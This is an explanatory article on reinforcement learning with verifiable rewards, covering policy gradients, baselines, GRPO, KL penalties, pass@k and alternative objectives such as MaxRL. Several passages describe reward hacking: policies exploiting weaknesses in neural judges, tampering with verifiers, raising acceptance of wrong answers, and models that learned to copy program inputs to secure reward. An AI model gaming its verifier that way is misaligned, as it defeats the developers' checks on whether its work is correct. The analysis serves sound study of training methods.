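# How training on a verifier's verdicts raises the probability of correct answers, and what this assumes

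## Models, verifiers and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several responses to a question, a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training adjusts the model to make responses like the accepted ones more likely. RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first ChatGPT. In RLHF, the score for a response comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and RLVR replaces that model with the verifier.

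For example, suppose a language model is asked how many hours two pipes need to fill a tank together, if one alone takes 2 hours and the other alone takes 8. In one hour the two pipes fill 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 of the tank, so the answer is 8/5 hours. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability 0.29 before any RLVR.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a question x and a response made of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

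π(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Multiplying token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gives a three-token response a probability of 0.36. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so any particular one is very rare. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give a probability of about 0.00004. The figure of 0.29 for the tank question is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in the right answer. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, likewise write the probability of a correct answer as the total probability that the model places on the set of correct responses.

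The token probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. At each position the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others. Small changes compound over a response. If the probability of every token in the thousand-token response rises from 0.990 to 0.991, the whole response becomes about 2.7 times as probable. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so a change made for the tank problem can alter the answers to other questions.

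### One round of training

Many published algorithms share one loop, which Davis and Recht describe in four steps: pick some questions, let the model respond, have an outside source label the responses good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the labeled responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this loop to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled responses per question, or 512 responses per update.

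DeepSeek-AI prompted the model to put its reasoning trace z between one pair of tags and its final answer y between another. For a mathematics problem, a rule-based program took the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the reference answer y* stored with the question. For a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of prepared tests. An accepted response earned an accuracy reward of 1 and a rejected one 0, whatever its reasoning trace contained. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward, with equal weight, for using the tags properly, so the total was not purely 0 or 1.

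Now take 16 responses to the tank question. Say that 5 of them end in 8/5 and the verifier accepts those, while the other 11 end in 5 hours (the average of 2 and 8), 10 hours (the sum) or something else. The mean reward is 5/16, or 0.3125. This mean is the baseline, the level against which the procedure judges each response. Subtracting it from the reward gives the advantage, the weight that a response carries in the update: 0.6875 for each accepted response and −0.3125 for each rejected one. The update itself is

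θ ← θ + η × (1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(zᵢ, yᵢ | x)

where θ stands for the parameters, η for a small step size, G for the number of responses (here 16) and Aᵢ for the advantage of response i. The term ∇ log π(zᵢ, yᵢ | x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the log-probability of that response fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Why the sum of these pushes should make accepted responses more probable overall, including ones that nobody sampled, takes a short proof.

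Each response has a single advantage, so all its tokens get the same weight. Training therefore makes a sensible first step less likely if the response ends in the wrong answer, "10 hours", and a muddled step more likely if it ends in the correct answer, "8/5". When all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

### GRPO, the KL penalty and pass@k

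DeepSeek-AI used an update called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, which is usually about as large as the policy and requires extra memory and computation. GRPO instead uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the tank example the standard deviation is 0.46, so the advantages become 1.48 for an accepted response and −0.67 for a rejected one. Both PPO and GRPO also include a clipping rule that limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy.

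Most recipes penalise the policy π for moving away from the base model π₀, which is the model as it stands before RLVR begins. The base model may already have had further training after pretraining. In *Tulu 3* (2024) it had gone through instruction tuning and preference tuning, whereas for DeepSeek-R1-Zero it had gone through neither. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from the current policy. Training maximises the expected reward minus this penalty, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the base model.

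Suppose training raises the share of correct responses to the tank question from 0.29 to 0.60 without changing the relative proportions among the correct responses or among the wrong ones. The divergence is then 0.6 × log(0.60/0.29) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.71), or about 0.21. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.008, compared with a gain of 0.31 in average reward. Later recipes reduced the penalty further. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 and, every 400 steps, made the latest policy the new reference model for measuring divergence. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for models that use tools, omits the penalty to give the policy more room to explore. The effect of β also depends on the size of the reward. *Tulu 3* used a β of 0.05 for its smaller model, but its reward for a correct answer was 10 rather than 1.

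Evaluators usually report results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For the tank question, pass@1 is 0.29, pass@4 is 1 − 0.71⁴ = 0.75, and pass@16 is above 0.99. In practice, the true success rate is unknown and must be estimated from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that using the observed success rate in place of 0.29 in this formula gives a biased estimate. They instead draw n responses, with n at least k (they used 200), count the m correct ones, and calculate the fraction of all possible sets of k responses that contain at least one correct response. This fraction is 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

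### What a verifier can be

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, divide verifiers into answer checkers, execution-based checkers and model-based verifiers.

An answer checker compares the final answer with the reference answer by rule. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that follows the reasoning and parses it with a software library called Math-Verify. It wraps the reference answer in box notation before comparing the two, because parsing the bare reference answer can change the expression. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* took the last number in the response. If that rule looked only for whole numbers, it would read "8/5" as 5. For the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, *Tulu 3* used a scheme that tries three ways of extracting the answer.

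Some rule-based checks use no reference answer. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* ask the model to obey an explicit constraint on its output, and a small program tests whether it did. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counts such constraints as a separate type.

Execution-based checkers run the response. Usually the response is a computer program that must pass a set of unit tests, each of which gives it an input and checks the output. The HumanEval benchmark of Chen and colleagues has 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They ran the generated code in an isolated environment because unknown programs can do damage. Execution-based checkers also include proof checkers such as Lean, which go through a machine-readable proof and accept it only if every step follows.

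When rules handle answers badly, developers use a language model as the judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives one judge the extracted answer and the reference answer, without the question, and asks whether they are mathematically equivalent. Other developers train a small model for the job. The baseline verifier in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) is a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, fine-tuned on data from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether a predicted answer matches the reference. Such a judge can handle "1 hour and 36 minutes" where a string comparison fails, but it is a neural network with weaknesses that a policy may exploit. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks for that reason.

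### A short history

Williams (1992) described the update rule in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. His family of algorithms, called REINFORCE, multiplies the reward minus a baseline by the gradient of the log-probability of the output. He proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write reasoning for many questions, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the cycle. They noted that this approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, but paired it with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. *Tulu 3* introduced the term RLVR in November 2024 and used PPO. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based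 rewards. During the training of R1-Zero, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method has since become one stage among several. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, in which developers train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then distil them into a single model.

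### Acceptance and correctness

The acceptance probability p is the chance that the verifier accepts a response sampled from the policy. The correctness probability c is the chance that such a response is correct. Both depend on the question and the policy, and both can vary greatly between questions. For three HumanEval problems shown by Chen and colleagues, the chance that a sample from their model passes the tests is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

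Much of the literature works with only p or only c. Mroueh's "probability of success" is the chance of receiving reward 1, which is p. Chen and colleagues define a correct program as one that passes its unit tests, which makes p and c equal by definition. Davis and Recht assume that correct answers can be identified. These simplifications are reasonable for studying an algorithm, but they hide the step from p to c, on which the whole method depends. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits, and point out that a string-matching checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. A verdict can also be wrong because the reference answer is wrong, the answer was extracted incorrectly, or the policy was able to tamper with the verifier.

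Even defining c requires a choice about what counts as correct. Designers usually mean that the final answer is right, so a response that reaches 8/5 through two mistakes that cancel out is correct. Someone who cares about valid reasoning would call it an error to accept that response.

For the tank question, c is 0.29. If the verifier compares strings and rejects correct responses ending in "1.6", which make up 0.04 of that 0.29, then p is 0.25. If a lenient judge instead accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones with a total probability of 0.07, then p is 0.36. When the verifier makes no errors, p equals c. The two can also be equal if wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances happen to balance.

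The verifier's rewards are the only information about correctness in the update. Under the lenient judge, training might raise p from 0.36 to 0.46 by raising the probability of accepted correct responses from 0.29 to 0.39. It could also do so while that probability falls to 0.20 and the probability of accepted wrong responses rises to 0.26. The average reward is the same either way, so a developer who watches only the reward curve cannot tell which has happened. This leaves the question of when rewarding accepted responses raises c.

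## Why accepted responses become more probable

Training raises the acceptance probability p because the update follows, on average, the gradient of p, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases p fastest. This holds whether or not the accepted responses are correct. To conclude that correct answers also become more probable, we must also assume that p and c are equal.

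### The gradient of the acceptance probability

Write R(z, y) for the reward of a response, which is 1 or 0. The expected reward for a question is the sum, over every response the model could write, of its probability times its reward. Rejected responses add nothing to the sum and accepted ones add their full probability, so the expected reward is p:

p = Σ π(z, y | x) R(z, y)

As long as the verifier stays fixed, its verdict on a given text does not depend on the parameters. Only the probabilities do, so the gradient is

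∇p = Σ R(z, y) ∇π(z, y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it has a term for every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function itself, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇p = Σ π(z, y | x) R(z, y) ∇log π(z, y | x) = E[R ∇log π]

where E stands for the average over responses sampled from the model. Each term now carries the probability of drawing that response, so sampling does the weighting. It is enough to draw some responses, multiply each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and take the mean. This estimate is unbiased: a single estimate may be well off, but the estimates average out to exactly ∇p.

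Davis and Recht derive the rule this way and note that the update looks like supervised fine-tuning, except that the model itself wrote the texts it is trained on. The formula uses only the verifier's verdict, so the verifier can be a string comparison or a set of unit tests, even though neither has a derivative.

The formula also explains how 16 samples can affect accepted responses that were not sampled. Moving along ∇p raises the total probability of all accepted responses. If a parameter change makes the model more likely to add the rates 1/2 and 1/8, it does so in thousands of differently worded solutions. Some accepted responses may still become less likely, as long as others gain more probability than these lose.

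### Subtracting a baseline

Training uses the advantage, not the raw reward. The two give the same average update because probabilities always add up to 1. Whatever the parameters, the sum of π over all responses is 1, so its gradient is zero, and the same rule for logarithms turns this into E[∇log π] = 0. Multiplying by a number b changes nothing, so

E[(R − b) ∇log π] = ∇p − b × 0 = ∇p

The number b may depend on almost anything except the response it is used to judge. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a second network to predict the reward and gave it information that the policy didn't have, such as the reference answer or, for Sudoku, the solved grid. In all four of their comparisons, the policy earned more reward than it did with an ordinary prediction network. The extra information didn't change the average update, so the benefit came from less noise.

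The group mean in GRPO breaks the condition, since each response's own reward is part of the mean. The damage is slight. In the group with 5 accepted responses out of 16, the 15 companions of an accepted response include 4 accepted ones, so a baseline made from the companions alone gives an advantage of 11/15, or 0.733. The group mean gives 0.6875, which is 15/16 of that. Venkatraman and colleagues show that the ratio is the same for every response, and *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write GPU programs, derives the same factor for the expected gradient. The average step is about 6% shorter and points the same way. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a separate matter, which changes how much weight each question gets.)

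With no baseline, a rejected response has weight zero and no effect. With a baseline of 0.29 its weight is −0.29, and the update pushes its probability down. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, give an identity that shows why both procedures are right. Let g⁺ be the average of ∇log π over accepted responses and g⁻ the average over rejected ones. Since the overall average is zero, p g⁺ + (1 − p) g⁻ = 0, and therefore

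∇p = p g⁺ = −(1 − p) g⁻ = p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)

Training can raise the probability of accepted responses, lower the probability of rejected ones, or do both. On average, all three methods shift probability toward accepted responses, because any probability the rejected set loses must go to the accepted set.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems using only the rejected responses. One of them, Qwen3-4B, reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on the MATH test set, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. Training the same model on accepted responses alone failed to improve it, even though the exact gradients of the two objectives are identical. The difference must come from departures from the exact gradient, such as estimating it from only eight samples per question and taking several steps on each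 batch. Zhu and colleagues explain that raising a sampled token's probability lowers the probability of every alternative, including those that lead to other correct solutions, while lowering it spreads the probability over the alternatives roughly in proportion to how probable they already were.

A baseline can also affect which output training settles on. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for formatting, so a wrong response with its tags in place earned 1 and a correct one earned 2. Without a baseline, either response would become more probable whenever it was sampled, so a chance run of wrong responses would make further wrong responses more likely. Williams describes such a process, for a unit with two possible outputs, as a biased random walk that has some chance of settling on the worse output. In his example, a baseline between the two rewards prevents this because every sample then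 moves the unit toward the better output. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, prove a related result for natural policy gradient, an algorithm that makes larger changes after rarer actions. It can settle permanently on an inferior action without a baseline, but it converges to the best action when the baseline is the expected reward and the step size is suitable. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so Mei and colleagues attribute the baseline's benefit to less aggressive updates rather than to lower variance, the usual explanation.

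### The tank question with a single logit

The smallest model that shows the whole mechanism has one parameter, s, which can be any real number. The model produces an accepted response with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and a rejected one otherwise; s is called the logit of p. For the tank question, with an error-free verifier, p = 0.29 and s = −0.895.

The derivative of log p with respect to s is 1 − p, or 0.71, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p, or −0.29. Without a baseline, an accepted sample contributes 1 × 0.71 and a rejected one contributes 0. The average is 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206, which is p(1 − p), the derivative of p itself. With a baseline of 0.29, an accepted sample contributes 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.504 and a rejected one contributes (−0.29) × (−0.29) = 0.084. The average is still 0.206, but the standard deviation of a single contribution drops from 0.32 to 0.19. Rejected samples now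 contribute too, because making rejection less likely means raising s.

A step of size 1 along the exact gradient moves s from −0.895 to −0.689, which raises p from 0.29 to 0.334. The sampled group with 5 accepted responses gives a gradient estimate of 0.215, slightly above the true value, and a step of the same size along this estimate raises p to 0.336.

### Why average acceptance cannot fall

Real training covers many questions, and its objective is the average of p over them, written p̄ here. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study an idealised version called gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient: dθ/dt = ∇p̄. By the chain rule, the rate at which p̄ changes is the gradient of p̄ multiplied by the velocity of the parameters. The velocity is that same gradient, so

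dp̄/dt = ∇p̄ · ∇p̄ = ‖∇p̄‖²

A squared length is never negative, so average acceptance never falls. It may stop rising before it reaches 1, because the flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. Williams reports that algorithms of this family tend to end at local optima. With a KL penalty, Moya and colleagues show that p̄ minus the penalty never falls. Since the penalty is zero at the base model and positive elsewhere, p̄ can fall during training, but never below its starting value.

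In the one-logit model the gradient is p(1 − p), so p rises at a rate of p²(1 − p)². This rate peaks at 0.0625 when p = 0.5. It is 0.042 at p = 0.29, but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. With exact gradients and steps of size 1, the tank question starts at p = 0.29 and reaches 0.50 after 4 steps, 0.90 after 17 and 0.99 after about 110. A question that starts at 0.01 needs more than 100 steps just to reach 0.29. If p is exactly 0 or 1, it does not change, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same for a similar two-outcome model in *Rate or Fate?*

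Learning is slow at both ends outside the toy model too, because the factor p(1 − p) also appears in front of Suk and Duan's general formula, where g⁺ − g⁻ is the contrast between accepted and rejected responses. The samples contain almost no accepted responses to reinforce when p is near 0, and almost no rejected ones to suppress when p is near 1. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds the same factor in actual batches, with the observed share of accepted responses in place of p. At p = 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 contain no accepted response. In those groups, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is zero, so *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) sets every advantage to zero.

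### The premises

The argument that an RLVR update raises the average probability of a correct answer across the training questions depends on four premises.

1. Acceptance means correctness, so that p = c for every question. Without this, training still raises average acceptance, but average correctness may stand still or fall.
2. The sampled responses come from the current model. If they come from a different one, the mean of the sampled terms no longer estimates ∇p, and a step along it can lower p.
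3. The verifier accepts some of the sampled responses to a question and rejects others. If all the verdicts are the same, the question has no influence on the update.
4. The step is small and the gradient estimate is good. A step that is too long can overshoot, and a poor estimate can point the wrong way, so that p falls.

For the tank question, the third premise is nearly always true, because the chance that all 16 responses are wrong is 0.71¹⁶, or 0.4%. How often the premise fails on harder questions and how small a step has to be both depend on how rare correct answers are.

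Samples must come from the current model because training on correct responses from another source can lower p. This cannot happen in the one-logit model, where every accepted sample raises p. Suppose instead that the model can write just twelve texts in reply to the tank question, each with its own logit. One correct text adds the rates and has probability 0.28. Another correct text uses the formula (2 × 8)/(2 + 8) and has probability 0.01. Ten wrong texts have probability 0.071 each. Now suppose an outdated copy of the model supplies the samples and writes only the formula text, which the verifier always accepts. A step of size 1, without a baseline, raises the formula text's logit by 0.99 and lowers each other text's logit by that text's own probability. The common correct text loses more probability than the formula text gains, so p drops from 0.29 to 0.265, although every response in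 the batch was correct. The current model would write the formula text only once in a hundred samples on average, and the other samples would more than make up for it.

In practice this premise is never exactly true. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another, built for precision. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes two sources of mismatch. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, and the parameters change while training works through a batch. The numerical differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, because the two programs may send the same token through different parts. The standard remedy is to multiply each sample's weight by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability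 under the model that generated it. With exact ratios, this restores the correct average. But tiny discrepancies per token can compound over a long response, so most recipes cap the ratios, which introduces some bias.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that traces the collapse of GRPO runs to stale samples, with a feedback loop that sustains this bias across weight synchronisations. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) points out that even a sound update may not improve the policy users get, because it improves the policy as the training software computes it, while users get the one the generating software computes.

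### What does not follow

The four premises guarantee a rise only in the average probability of acceptance. Moya and colleagues note that acceptance on a particular question can fall while the average rises. For example, if the probability falls from 0.29 to 0.27 on the tank question and rises from 0.40 to 0.50 on another, the average rises from 0.345 to 0.385. This can happen at any step because the questions share parameters.

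A higher probability of accepted responses also doesn't mean that the reasoning has improved. The expected reward depends on the total probability of accepted responses, not on how that total is divided among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the objective as completely flat in this respect, since a model that always writes one accepted text scores as well as a model that spreads its probability over all of them. Suppose a fifth of the correct responses to the tank question reach 8/5 by luck, through mistakes that cancel out. If training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, a fifth of them will still be lucky when c reaches 0.90, and the probability of a lucky response will have risen from 0.058 to 0.18.

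## What different update rules maximise

For a single question, the common update rules all increase p and differ only in how strongly they do so. But training covers thousands of questions that share the same parameters, so a rule that gives some questions more weight than others no longer maximises the plain average of p. Davis and Recht showed that it instead maximises the average of h(p), where h is an increasing function that depends on how the rule computes its advantages.

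### From advantages to an objective

The result covers any rule in which the advantage of a response depends only on its own verdict and on how many other responses in its group the verifier accepts. A response in a group of G gets advantage bₙ if the verifier accepts it and aₙ otherwise, where n is the number of the other G − 1 responses that the verifier accepts.

The key step of the proof is to hold n fixed. The responses are independent draws, so n carries no information about the chosen one, and aₙ and bₙ behave like constants. By the gradient identity, the accepted case contributes bₙ∇p on average. The rejected case contributes −aₙ∇p, since the average of ∇log π over all responses is zero. For a given n, the expected update is therefore (bₙ − aₙ)∇p. Averaging over n, which follows a binomial distribution, gives h′(p)∇p with

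h′(p) = Σₙ (bₙ − aₙ) × C(G−1, n) × pⁿ (1−p)^(G−1−n)

By the chain rule, h′(p)∇p is the gradient of h(p). If an accepted response always gets a larger advantage than a rejected one, h′ is positive, so h increases with p.

Plain REINFORCE gives accepted responses an advantage of 1 and rejected ones 0, so h′(p) = 1 and h(p) = p. Another common rule averages ∇log π over the accepted responses only and skips the question if there are none. Because it divides by the number of accepted responses rather than the number sampled, a single accepted response out of 16 counts 16 times as much as under REINFORCE. This rule gives h′(p) = (1 − (1−p)^G)/p, which approaches 1/p as the group size G grows, so h approaches log p.

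GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a large group is close to √(p(1−p)). Its h′ is therefore about 1/√(p(1−p)), so h is about 2 arcsin √p. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings h closer to the identity.

The proof also shows how to design a rule for a chosen smooth h. Setting bₙ − aₙ to h′(n/(G−1)) gives a rule whose objective approximates h. The theorem leaves out clipping and repeated steps on one batch, so it describes an idealised version of each algorithm.

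### Which questions each rule favours

The derivative h′(p) is the weight a rule puts on a question's gradient. The rows for 16 samples come from the binomial sum above.

| Rule | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over accepted responses, very large group | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| The same, 16 samples | roughly log p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
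| GRPO, very large group | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, 16 samples | roughly 2 arcsin √p | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The logarithm gives more weight to hard questions. GRPO gives more weight to both hard and easy questions than to those in between. With large groups, the weights for the tank question, at p = 0.29, are 1 for REINFORCE, 3.4 for the logarithm and 2.2 for GRPO. With groups of only 16 samples, the weights on very hard questions are far smaller than these formulas give, because most groups contain no accepted response.

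Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, write that GRPO emphasises questions with very low or very high p, whereas *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* says that it concentrates on intermediate ones. Both are right, because GRPO's weight is largest at the extremes but multiplies ∇p, which contains the factor p(1−p) and so is smallest there. In the one-logit model, the complete push on the logit is p(1−p) under REINFORCE, √(p(1−p)) under GRPO and 1−p under the logarithm. At p = 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, GRPO's push is 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10, which is still largest in the middle but less concentrated there than REINFORCE's 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01. Of the three, only the logarithm pushes hardest on the hardest questions, at 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

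If the rare accepted response to a hard question is wrong, the logarithm amplifies it just as strongly as it would a correct one.

### The logarithm as a target

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) argues that log p should have been the objective from the start. Ordinary supervised learning trains a classifier to maximise the log-probability of the correct label. The paper argues that reinforcement learning on expected reward became the standard for reasoning only because sampling a response is not differentiable.

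Their method, MaxRL, starts from the series for the logarithm:

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …]

Since (1−p)ᵏ is 1 − pass@k, taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

The gradient of pass@k is k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p. Dividing by k and summing over all k gives ∇p a total weight of 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … = 1/p. REINFORCE keeps only the first term of this series. The later terms matter most when p is small. For the tank question, where p = 0.29, the series is 1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + … = 3.45.

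No finite group of samples can estimate the whole series, but Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging over the accepted responses in a group of N gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms. Adding samples therefore changes the objective in MaxRL as well as reducing noise, whereas under REINFORCE it only reduces noise. At p = 0.01, the weight is 14.9 with 16 samples and 72 with 128.

The version used in training differs from GRPO only in dividing by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. In the tank group, where 5 of 16 responses were accepted, the advantages are 2.2 for an accepted response and −1 for a rejected one, compared with 1.48 and −0.67 under GRPO. Groups with no accepted response contribute nothing, which reduces the number of terms from N to N − 1.

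Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet image classification, where they could also maximise the log-probability exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed exact training, while REINFORCE barely improved from its low starting point. They then trained a small transformer on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 samples it beat GRPO with 128. RLOO is REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other responses as baseline, so it also maximises p.

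On the fixed set of problems in GSM8K, MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in 7 of the 8 cases. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k, and MaxRL's pass@1 was similar or better.

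Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with 8 samples per question while testing their own method. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 over five benchmarks was 16.1% with GRPO and 16.9% with MaxRL. Pass@64 differed more, at 32.6% with GRPO and 37.7% with MaxRL, and GRPO's result was below the base model's 33.8%. Their method, which weights a question by how its p ranks among recent questions, did slightly better than MaxRL on both measures (17.1% and 39.9%).

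The benefit seems to depend on how many hard questions remain. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* tested several rules whose weights grow like 1/p for small p. On arithmetic puzzles that the base model solved about 2.5% of the time, these rules reached a success rate of about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO and RLOO. For two models that had already had supervised fine-tuning and started at 30% to 40%, the choice of rule made no meaningful difference. Yang (2026) also saw no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation in *ANCORA*, a system that trains a model to write and solve program-verification problems, but only in early runs without proper controls.

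There is also a theoretical case for GRPO's weights. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* derives the h′ that raises a single question's p from low to high fastest, given a fixed total weight along the way. When speed is measured in updates, the best h′ is GRPO's 1/√(p(1−p)). The number of samples needed to find an accepted response grows like 1/p, so when speed is measured in samples, the best h′ becomes 1/(p√(1−p)). For hard questions, this is close to 1/p, the logarithm's weight.

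### Rewards other than 0 and 1

Some tasks have graded rewards, such as the speed of a program, so a single p doesn't describe performance. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) turns a graded reward into many yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold between 0 and 1. The method takes the logarithm of the probability that a response's reward exceeds each threshold, and maximises the average of these logarithms. When rewards are only 0 or 1, every threshold gives the same probability, so the method reduces to MaxRL.

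A policy that always earns 0.5 and one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise both have a mean reward of 0.5. The new objective is much higher for the second policy, because the first has zero probability of exceeding any threshold above 0.5 and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to speed up C++ programs, with the speedup as the reward for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which reliably gives a reward of about 1. The tail-likelihood policy reached a mean reward of 2.92, and its best program out of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. It also wrote incorrect programs more often than the copying policies, whose outputs were correct more than 98% of the time.

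### Does the choice of h matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity. With a single question, maximising h(p) is the same as maximising p. With many questions, a sufficiently expressive model can bring every p to 1, which is optimal for every increasing h. They compare choosing h to choosing between the hinge loss and the logistic loss for a classifier, neither of which is best for every task. They allow that h may affect how training proceeds.

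They also doubt that log p should be called a likelihood when a question has several correct responses. The tank question has many correct solutions but only one correct final answer. Tajwar and colleagues treat the reasoning trace as a hidden variable, so p is the total probability of the answer 8/5 over all traces, and log p is an ordinary log-likelihood. That reading doesn't apply to a programming question with countless correct programs. Sun and colleagues object more broadly that the classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume data from a fixed distribution, whereas in RLVR the distribution of responses changes with the policy. Calling log p a likelihood is therefore not enough to justify it as the better target, and the case for it has to rest on how training behaves.

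Two questions are enough to test both positions. Suppose first that each question has its own logit, so the model can bring both to p = 1. The tank question starts at p = 0.29 and a harder one at p = 0.01. The logarithm's larger weights also produce larger steps, which would give it an unfair advantage, so Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, recommends comparing objectives at equal step length. With exact gradients and every step scaled to length 1, the average of the two acceptance probabilities changes as follows.

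| Rule | Start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logarithm | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The average of p eventually approaches 1 under all three rules, as Davis and Recht say, but which rule is ahead before then depends on the number of steps taken. REINFORCE leads at first because it follows the gradient of the average, the direction in which a short step raises the average fastest. Its early gains come mostly from the tank question, where p nearly reaches 1 while p on the hard question stays near 0.01. The logarithm rule raises p on both questions and is far ahead by the seventh step.

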